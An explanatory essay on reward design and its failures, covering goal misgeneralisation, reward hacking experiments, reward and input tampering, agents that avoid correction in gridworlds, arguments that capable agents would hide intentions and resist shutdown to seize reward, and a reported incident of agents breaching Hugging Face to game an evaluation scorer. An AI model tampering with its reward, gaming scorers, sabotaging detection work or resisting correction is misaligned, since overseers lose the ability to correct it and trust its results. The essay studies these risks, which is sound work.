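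In another test, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields offered protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. When these agents played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

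Like the agent in that example, an agent that chopped trees for reward and never stopped learning changed its own environment by succeeding. The trees grew back faster when more of them remained. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward, and by the time it was skilled it had learned to chop even when few trees were left. It cleared most of its worlds completely and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back. Continued learning from a correct signal can therefore repair a wrong goal only if the damage is reversible.

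Such errors can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked for the value of 6.

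### Choosing what the agent trains on

These results suggest varying the training environments, but random variation may produce too few informative ones. Suppose one house in 1,000 has a dock with a white light. A robot that seeks green lights loses 10 units of reward in that house and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is 0.01, and a training method that only approximately maximises average reward may never eliminate that loss. A designer could instead minimise the largest regret across all houses, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a house and the reward the robot gets there. The robot's regret in the white-light house is 10, however rare such houses are.

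*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In gridworld experiments, agents trained on randomly generated levels misgeneralised, while those trained on levels selected by regret were more robust. The regret-based methods did not always find the minimax regret policy, so the guarantee did not fully apply in practice. The guarantee also doesn't help when none of the available levels distinguishes the intended goal from the learned one. For example, if the level generator can only produce docks with green lights, an agent that seeks green lights incurs no regret on any level.

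A designer can also let the agent learn from the new setting without rewarding it there. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE generalised to the coin after it continued training on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels. This is useful when a designer can observe the new conditions but cannot score them.

### Searching for overvalued plans

Errors in the learned value function matter more in an agent that plans. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that an agent usually judges a complex plan with its learned value function, because the fixed signal responds only after something has happened. The plans that make planning worthwhile are often new, so the value function has had no training on them.

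A critic can be right on average and still mislead a planner. Suppose the robot has a familiar plan worth 5, which the critic values correctly, and some unfamiliar plans, each worth 3. The critic's error on each unfamiliar plan is +3, 0 or −3 with equal probability, so the critic rates each one at 6, 3 or 0. The robot picks the plan with the highest rating, so if any unfamiliar plan is rated 6, the robot chooses a plan worth 3 over the one worth 5.

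| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance of picking one of them | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.33 |
| 3 | 70% | 3.59 |
| 10 | 98% | 3.03 |

Even though the critic's errors average zero, the robot tends to choose a plan that the critic has overrated. As with the faulty welfare score, a wider search makes this more likely. After carrying out the plan, the robot can correct that plan's value, but next time it may choose a different overrated plan. Byrnes notes that for some plans, such as editing the reward function, a correction afterwards comes too late.

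One remedy is to filter the targets an agent proposes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose a target state and then plan towards it. A separate estimator estimates whether the agent can reach the target, and can reject it. If the estimator makes fewer mistakes, the planner should favour fewer bad targets, but the estimator is also learned and has to evaluate unfamiliar targets too.

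Learned reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, show the same effect. The simplest way to optimise against one is best-of-n: generate n answers and return the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller proxy models learned from its judgements, and the researchers optimised answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score. It typically rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

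gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and is back to 0 at d = 5. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline milder.

Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the original model.

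### Is reward what a trained agent seeks?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that a trained agent will seek reward in the first place. His slogan is "reward is not the optimization target", and his argument concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. In simplified form, the update after action a in state s is

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

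The last factor is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. Reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction, but the rule doesn't require the policy to represent reward.

When the owners praise the household robot for clearing a plate, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the plate and reach for it. The microphone played no part in the decision, so the update doesn't strengthen any interest in the microphone. If the robot later discovers that a recording of praise would produce reward, then on Turner's account it has no motive to play one, because its training built a tendency to clear plates. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably rather get reward with the task unfinished than finish the task without reward.

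Turner argues that when developers select for high reward, they need not get agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanied it. If the rewarded goal was always the only red object, training also favoured reaching red objects. Reward, like the green light, is therefore one of several things the agent could have learned to pursue, and nothing in the data favours it over the others.

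Heroin is the usual example. It would strongly activate a person's built-in reward system, yet most people do not seek it, and one reason is that they have never taken it. In a simple choice among actions, the average push that a policy gradient gives towards action a is proportional to

π(a) × [r(a) − average reward]

If an agent takes an ordinary action half the time and the action's reward is 1 above average, the expected push toward that action is 0.5. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of taking heroin and the reward is 1,000 above average, the expected push is 0.001. Most such agents will never take heroin, so their actual push toward it will be 0. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which would be unsafe for a robot near a staircase.

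Byrnes adds that people also avoid addictive drugs on purpose, because they foresee what the drugs would do to their desires. He classes this as goal misgeneralisation, since the person acts on the value function's low estimate of the drug even though the reward function would score it highly. Some people with an opioid addiction even take naltrexone, which blocks the reward. Most of us approve of this, but a designer who wrote the reward function and expected the agent to follow it would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

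Some people do try heroin and then organise their lives around it, so inexperience protects an agent's goals only until it experiences the reward directly. The protection also depends on the reward matching the task well during training. If a robot's owners sometimes praised it for work that only looked finished, training would have favoured a policy that aimed at praise over one that aimed at a clean table, because the first would have collected more reward.

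Contributors to an online discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, object on more technical grounds that a simple training rule can produce a policy that does track reward. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A network with no inputs learns to choose left, and if someone swaps the rewards after training, it keeps choosing left forever. But if a network has a memory and sees its past rewards, and the rewards are swapped repeatedly during training, it learns a procedure for finding reward. After a later swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen.

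The lever game refutes the claim that policy gradients can never produce reward-seeking behaviour, but Turner's claim is weaker. The game has no task apart from the reward, so it cannot show which the network would pursue if the two differed. Shah and colleagues' agent could also observe its past rewards, and it still followed the misleading bot. It had little reason to learn to use those rewards during training, because the expert had always been right.

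Another contributor points to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which chose moves by searching for the best combination of predicted and simulated results. Turner's argument was about agents without such a search, but LeCun's design includes one. Its planner searches for low values of the fixed signal itself when it computes the intrinsic cost of each predicted state, and for whatever the critic has learned to value when it relies on the critic. The household robot could therefore seek reward in the short plans it can simulate fully and green lights in the longer ones. This does not settle whether it would tamper with the signal.

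### Updating the critic too little or too much

Trying to correct a misguided critic with more training on the signal raises a dilemma about how long an agent's desires should keep adapting to its reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls stopping too early under-sculpting and continuing too long over-sculpting.

The household robot could have either problem. If its critic stops learning at the factory, the robot will park beside the router for years. If the critic keeps learning indefinitely, the robot will eventually discover that a television programme full of compliments triggers its praise drive.

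Byrnes doubts that agents learn the intended goal before the loopholes, as ordinary early stopping would need them to. Both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" require a model of what others believe, but he expects an agent to learn not to get caught first, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching it. He therefore considers limiting updates more selectively. An engineer might locate a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's network, edit the critic to value it very highly, and prevent later updates from weakening that desire or making any other as strong. Or the agent might limit the updates itself, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. This is welcome if the agent's present desires are good, but it also prevents people from correcting bad ones.

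Byrnes thinks the main problem with under-sculpting, more serious than its dependence on early experience, is that concepts are bundles of associations that can conflict in new situations. Suppose an agent values human flourishing and considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon their faith. The plan fits some associations of "flourishing" and conflicts with others. A person in doubt would imagine the situation from several angles and notice how they felt about it, in effect consulting their innate drives again. An agent whose desire was inserted by hand has no such drives to consult. Byrnes thinks people overlook this because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good", so they unknowingly draw on their whole moral sense when they test the concept on a strange case.

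One reader of the post disagreed, writing that current language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up from text and later training. The reader also thought that culture supplies much of human morality, noting that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting. If so, an agent could extend its concepts by learning from culture, with less need for built-in social drives. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in the post, arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so an odd scenario is less new to a language model than it looks. The two positions predict different behaviour in situations that no text has described, which are hard to test in advance.

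### Does gaming a reward spread to other behaviour?

Language models, unlike Turner's original examples, are trained on text about rewards, tests and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not accounted for this, and that training might well reinforce existing thoughts about reward. If so, learning to game one reward might also change how a model behaves on other tasks.

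In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of gaming the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short program. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although the examples contained nothing like this.

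Those models copied written examples, but MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests had run. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to fake good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. The researchers supplied the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

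Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures reduced the spread of misbehavior beyond the cheating itself: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. Training rewarded the same actions with or without that instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned.

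*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), which Turner co-wrote, reports a related effect. The researchers prompted a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the remaining honest answers without the prompt. The model then cheated more often than it had before training, apparently because the reasoning in those answers still discussed cheating.

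## Can an agent satisfy a fixed signal without doing the task?

A robot that learns exactly the goals its signal rewards may still not do its work. The household robot, for example, could play recorded thanks into its own microphone even if its reward function were stored in read-only memory.

### The function and its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* models this situation in two steps, which in simplified form are

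observation = O(state)

reward = R(observation)

The robot can earn more reward by changing the state, for example by clearing the table and being thanked for it. It can also change the reward function R (reward-function tampering) or that function's input O (input tampering).

The paper gives examples of both kinds of tampering. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat and sleep. The paper treats this as tampering with the reward function. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and it stops driving. People do something similar when they use virtual reality to feel that they are somewhere more interesting.

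An agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relationship between its sensor readings and the features that matter to the task outside the range the designer intended. The relationship may vary within that range, for example when the robot turns its head. Holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera pushes it outside the range, even though the camera still correctly records what is in front of it. This makes input tampering hard to define by looking at the sensor alone.

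In one small gridworld, the agent can see only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, which moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

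An agent that satisfies its signal by covering its camera also blinds itself, which can deter it if it needs the same camera to find its way around. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent, because the agent can cover that camera and still see.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves in this way. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to change what it observes. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

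| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets the reward reading to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Supplies those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions | Supplies a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out theories about the world | Does not use it consistently |

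The knowledge seeker gains little from the box because it would see only what it had programmed and learn nothing about the outside world. Curious agents in practice have other weaknesses, such as attraction to a noisy TV.

For the reinforcement learner, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let this probability be p, let rewards range from 0 to 1, and let r be the average reward for honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), if we generously assume that honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

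p > pr + 1 − p, or p > 1/(2 − r)

The agent uses the box by the time p exceeds about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5, or about 0.91 if honest work earns 0.9. So rewarding honest work well can delay self-deception, but an agent that becomes sure enough of the box will use it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for agents that can rewrite their own code, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* analyses it in detail. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and evaluates the whole future with the reward function it has now. If Rₖ is the function at step k, the two ways of scoring a plan are

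Standard: Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

Present function: Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose the household robot could replace its reward function with one that gives +1 on every step. If it did this and then stood idle for the next 100 steps, it would score 100 under the standard rule. Under its present function it would score 0, because nobody would praise it, so it has no reason to make the change.

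The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. In one version of the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects this error, and standing on certain tiles lets the agent edit the function itself. The best behaviour depends on how the agent plans.

| How the agent scores plans | What the best agent does |
|---|---|
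| By whatever reward function it will have later | Edits the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| By the present function, allowing for its effect on later choices | Avoids the user and the editing tiles, and collects rocks |
| By the present function, ignoring later changes to it | Does not avoid the user or edit the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent in the second row predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which its current reward function rates as a loss. The agent in the third row plans as if its reward function will always favor rocks, so it has no incentive to avoid the correction or to protect the function from accidental damage. It may also waste effort carrying rocks to the goal area and later removing them.

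These results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a gridworld. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can still tamper with its inputs. When the robot considers playing a recording of "thank you", that function gives +1 to the microphone reading the robot expects. Bill Hibbard therefore proposed applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, since a robot that plays itself a recording can still know that nobody has thanked it.

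LeCun's planner combines versions of both ideas by applying its current cost function to the states its world model predicts. Editing the cost function would therefore not help it, as long as it judged the edit by the cost function it had at the time. It would still play the recording if its state description included only the sound of praise, but not if the description included the owners' approval.

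Belief-based rewards also require the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, although retraining can change how the agent represents them. An agent that anticipates this might try to prevent further training of its world model. The beliefs also need to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this requirement but argues that an agent with false beliefs has simpler problems than wireheading, such as the risk of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself.

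A reward function could instead depend on everything the agent has observed and done. In principle, it could then reward only the correct sequence of actions, which would make faking observations pointless. But a designer who knew that sequence could program it directly.

### A reset button for three needs

Another possible safeguard is to limit the reward an agent can get by tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a homeostatic reward, after a reward the same author had found by search also failed when agents could reset their needs.

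The agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. (In one of the tasks, closing a door counted too.) Each need h ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount on every step. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, and the other events reduced their needs by up to 1. The total drive and the reward were

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r = D(before) − D(after)

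The agents also received a reward of up to 1 for completing the task, which was smaller the longer they took. They learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. In the main test, an action that normally does nothing instead set all three needs to zero, without any penalty.

In the first task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four settings, with and without the reset. The settings combined two growth rates with two versions of PPO, one of which normalises the learning signal by rescaling it within each batch of experience. An agent counted as solving the task if its success rate averaged at least 90 per cent near the end of training.

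| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In the second task, KeyCorridor, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. None of the 20 agents with the reset solved the task, while all 20 agents without the reset did.

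The reward for satisfying needs helped until the agents could get it without doing the task. In DoorKey with normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone. Adding slow-growing needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

### Why the reset could earn only 0.75

The size of this failure is surprising because the agents had little to gain from the reset. Without discounting, the need rewards over an episode of T steps add up to the starting drive minus the final one, as in the earlier homeostatic example:

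(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D_T cannot be negative, and D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. With a discount factor γ, collecting the terms for each D gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Every term after D₀ is either zero or subtracted, so the limit is still 0.75. A press resets D to 0, which is within D's normal range, so the limit still holds.

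Repeated pressing gains the agent nothing extra. Suppose it presses on the first step and earns the full 0.75. If nothing else relieves its needs and each grows by 1/160 per step, each need reaches 0.1 after 16 steps. The total drive is then 0.03, and the agent's rewards since the first press add up to −0.03. A second press earns 0.03, which only cancels that loss.

An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75 per episode. To find out how much an agent could earn by solving it, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and replayed it in the real environment with one or two button presses added. At the growth rates used in the reset tests, the best of these combinations always earned at least 1.46 after discounting. An agent that maximised its total reward would press the button once or twice and still solve the task.

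Metoyer made these comparisons after the experiments and assumed that the agent could see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 area. The comparisons still suggest that the reward did not favour abandoning the task and that the failure came from learning.

### What the agents learned instead

Most of the agents with the reset hardly learned a policy and chose among their seven actions almost at random. The median entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is ln 7, or about 1.946. Agents typically picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes.

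A random agent would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents' median was between 6 and 10 per cent when their needs grew slowly, and between 19 and 27 per cent when their needs grew quickly, so simply calling them addicted to the button would be misleading. Their needs stayed low anyway, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from meeting their needs.

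Metoyer's proposed explanation is that an agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which is enough to keep its needs low. Changing its policy then adds little need reward, except by timing the presses better. Each press also produces an immediate reward, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal. In the DoorKey tests, 79 of the 80 agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, but most never learned to return. This result fits the explanation, which Metoyer did not test directly.

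Charging for each press solved the problem, at least in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, agents learned more slowly than without the button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode on average. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty needed to deter PPO agents is uncertain. The designer must also know about the button and be able to detect each press.

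Some agents found ways to relieve their needs without a reset and without doing the task. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. Each pick-up relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so this earned much less than solving the task. In KeyCorridor, agents also repeated pick-ups early in training, but by the end only 1 of 80 still did so often, and that agent also solved the task.

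Metoyer recorded predictions before each of the four rounds of tests, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Three of the failed hypotheses were that agents would keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1 and fail the task, that repeated pick-ups would also persist in KeyCorridor, and that needs that grow back would speed up learning. The predictions for the last three rounds have digital fingerprints that let readers check the files, but the times when he fixed the predictions are self-reported.

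The study is a single-author preprint that tested one learning algorithm in two small gridworlds. All the reset tests used the same setting for how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the agents that fail act almost at random. The program also failed to register door openings during the first episode in each copy of the training environment. None of this affects the 0.75 limit, but it might affect how many agents fail.

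### Would a capable agent seize its reward?

Metoyer's agents failed at a task that a better learner would have solved. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the opposite case, an agent capable enough to find the policy with the most reward. They compare such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once fully grown, the bear can take the fish from its trainer without performing.

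Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Training gives an agent reward for doing what people ask, and the agent learns to seek reward.
2. A capable agent works out how its reward reaches it. Each time it succeeded in the past, a number in a computer's memory went up.
3. It realises that changing the number directly would give it the maximum reward on every step, whether or not it did any tasks.
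4. People would probably stop it if they noticed, so it hides its intentions until it can prevent them from switching it off.

The second step relies on an ambiguity that more training data cannot remove. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that when people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrived every time people were satisfied during training. The household robot's green light was similarly ambiguous, and a designer could fix that by putting a white light on some docks, but it is much harder to reward an agent without sending it a reward.

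The fourth step follows from how much reward the agent could gain by tampering. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, honest work earns an average of 0.2 per step, and γ is 0.999. A lifetime of honest work is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.999) = 200, while a lifetime of maximum reward is worth 1,000. If people have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the agent as soon as it tampers, tampering is worth 500. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent raises the value to 900. The increase of 400 is twice the value of a lifetime of honest work, so the agent has a strong incentive to gain control over the people who might stop it.

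Ring and Orseau had already derived a simple version of this result. In their special case, an agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward on every step as long as nobody replaces its code. The best policy for collecting reward is therefore also the best policy for survival.

The main objection is to the first step, which assumes that the agent wants reward. On Turner's account, described in the previous section, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, and a trained agent need not want reward. An agent that wants clean tables would see no benefit in changing a number in memory, however well it understood the computer. The bear analogy takes the same assumption for granted, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it.

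Bengio and colleagues partly accept this, writing that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with actions that satisfy people. But they think a smarter agent would recognise the deeper cause of its past success. Recognising that cause would improve the agent's knowledge but need not change what it wants. People who learn that sugar tastes good because it helped their ancestors survive don't necessarily start to value calories more than taste.

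The objection is weaker for an agent that explicitly searches for plans with high predicted reward, because it is designed to seek reward, which is the first step in the argument. Whether it would seize the reward depends on how it evaluates those plans. If it uses its present reward function and reliable beliefs about the world, it would see no value in changing the reward number in memory. If it instead evaluates plans by predicting the number that will arrive in memory, Bengio and colleagues' argument applies directly.

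### Language models and their scorers

Experiments with language models have produced mild forms of reward tampering. Summarizing earlier research, Metoyer reports that Denison and colleagues trained models in environments that were easy to game, and that the models could then tamper with their own reward. Bengio and colleagues describe these results as weak tampering in engineered scenarios. Africa and Ting let models grade their own work and found that the grades became inflated when the reward depended on them.

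Models also interfere with scoring outside experiments designed to provoke it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the behaviour of agents at leading AI companies. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power.

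The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI said the agents did this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But after investigating at OpenAI for six days, METR concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents also worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats.

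This behaviour resembles input tampering, because the agents tried to make an existing scorer accept false evidence of success. It also suggests that agents can put great effort into manipulating a scoring system, which makes Bengio and colleagues' concern harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. But it gives little support to their prediction that an agent would try to secure its reward forever. The agents were trying to pass a particular evaluation, and an evaluation score need not lead to any reward in training. They may have learned to make tasks count as complete without wanting reward for its own sake.

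The agents' motives are also hard to establish from what they wrote, because their recorded reasoning may be unreliable. noze reports that METR found 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined to be spoofed.

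## Do an agent's preferences stay put when its signal is fixed?

An agent's preferences can change even if it never tampers with its signal. LeCun proposes an intrinsic cost that neither learning nor outside intervention can modify, partly to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its critic, the weights on its drives and the learned description of the world that the cost function takes as input. All three can change while the function's code stays the same.

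### Three routes of change

New experience retrains the critic all the time, usually for good reasons. Suppose the household robot's critic gives clearing the table a value of 0.8, because it brings praise 80 per cent of the time, and gives fetching biscuits a value of 0. Then a grandfather moves in who often asks for biscuits and always says thank you. If each trip moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, the value of fetching biscuits after n trips is

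1 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes 0.8 on the 16th trip. From then on the robot offers biscuits when it should be clearing the table, although the signal has given +1 for praise throughout.

The fixed signal helps reverse the change. When the grandfather moves out, three unrewarded trips lower the value of fetching biscuits from nearly 1 to 0.73, and the robot goes back to the table. The robot can recover this way only if it is still learning and still has the experiences that would correct it. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that an agent with general intelligence would keep its initial values while it learned from a complex environment. Its "factory settings" for good behaviour could become diluted, or the agent could discard them deliberately. *Bounded Alignment* is a position paper and reports no experiments.

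Resetting the weights can change behaviour abruptly. In the earlier choice between the table and the dock, with γ = 0.9, the robot still charges first when the weight on the battery drive falls from 1 to 0.2. The two options are equally good at a weight of about 0.11, and below that the robot clears the table first. An owner who lowered the weight a little each week and watched this choice would see no change until the robot switched.

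A different balance between drives is not always a fault. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* gives the example of a robot on an interstellar probe with nobody aboard, where concern for people would not usually drive its daily plans but might still drive its plans for the century. A monitor that looks for unusual weights therefore needs a separate baseline for each setting. Minai adds that an agent's drives change with ageing and injury. For example, if the household robot's worn battery falls to 20 per cent in two hours instead of six, the robot will spend much more of its day at the dock, even though its battery cost has not changed.

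A shift in the learned representation is harder to notice because it changes what the fixed function measures. Suppose the battery cost is 1 whenever a number z in the robot's description of the world is below 0.2. At the factory, z equals the charge on a scale from 0 to 1. Later training changes the encoding to

z = 0.5 + 0.5 × charge

The world model can still infer the charge from z, so it predicts as well as before. But z can no longer fall below 0.5, so the robot never incurs a battery cost, even when its battery is flat. An engineer who compared the cost function with the original would find no difference.

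The engineer could find the fault by running the battery down to 10 per cent and checking whether the cost is 1, but no equally simple test exists for a cost that estimates human welfare from unlabelled numbers.

### How slow is "immutable"?

The reader who treated "immutable" as extremely slow learning was thinking of the changes engineers make to a cost function when they release a new version of an agent.

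On this view, the rest of the agent should learn only as fast as people can adjust the cost function to match. If the representation drifts steadily,

largest error = drift per month × months between checks

Suppose the robot's internal reading of its battery charge drifts upwards by half a percentage point a month, and engineers recalibrate the cost function every six months. The error never exceeds 3 points. If the reading drifted ten times as fast, the error would reach 30 points before the next recalibration, and the robot would register an empty battery as 30 per cent full. To keep the error within 3 points, the engineers would have to recalibrate every 18 days.

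Checking a battery reading that often is feasible. Checking a cost that depends on human welfare would take much more work, which is why the reader wanted the most abstract levels of the world model to change so slowly. Lower levels could learn faster, so the robot could map a new kitchen in an hour while its concept of distress stayed the same until the next version.

A slow average rate is an incomplete safeguard because one bad training run could rescale z overnight. The proposal also assumes that the robot does not interfere with its own learning rates. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable* concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could tamper with every module, including the "immutable" one.

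### When would an agent protect its goals?

Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would usually choose to keep its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drive" for any tendency that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so a drive in this sense need not be part of a built-in signal. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained why goal preservation is one of these tendencies. A change of goals affects everything an agent does afterwards, and the agent judges the change by its current goals. For example, an agent that loves books would object to becoming one that burns them.

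Even a mild change can look bad by this standard. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The exceptions are cases where an agent expects that changing its goals will serve its present ones better. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show it to a rival, because a credible threat could deter an attack. An agent that had run out of money might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Omohundro also mentions stranger cases, such as a goal that refers to the agent's own stored goals.

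Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each of their agents has a utility function that rates situations from 0 to 1, and the agent can replace this function as part of any action. The paper compares three ways of valuing a plan, similar to those used by the three agents in the gridworld with rocks and diamonds.

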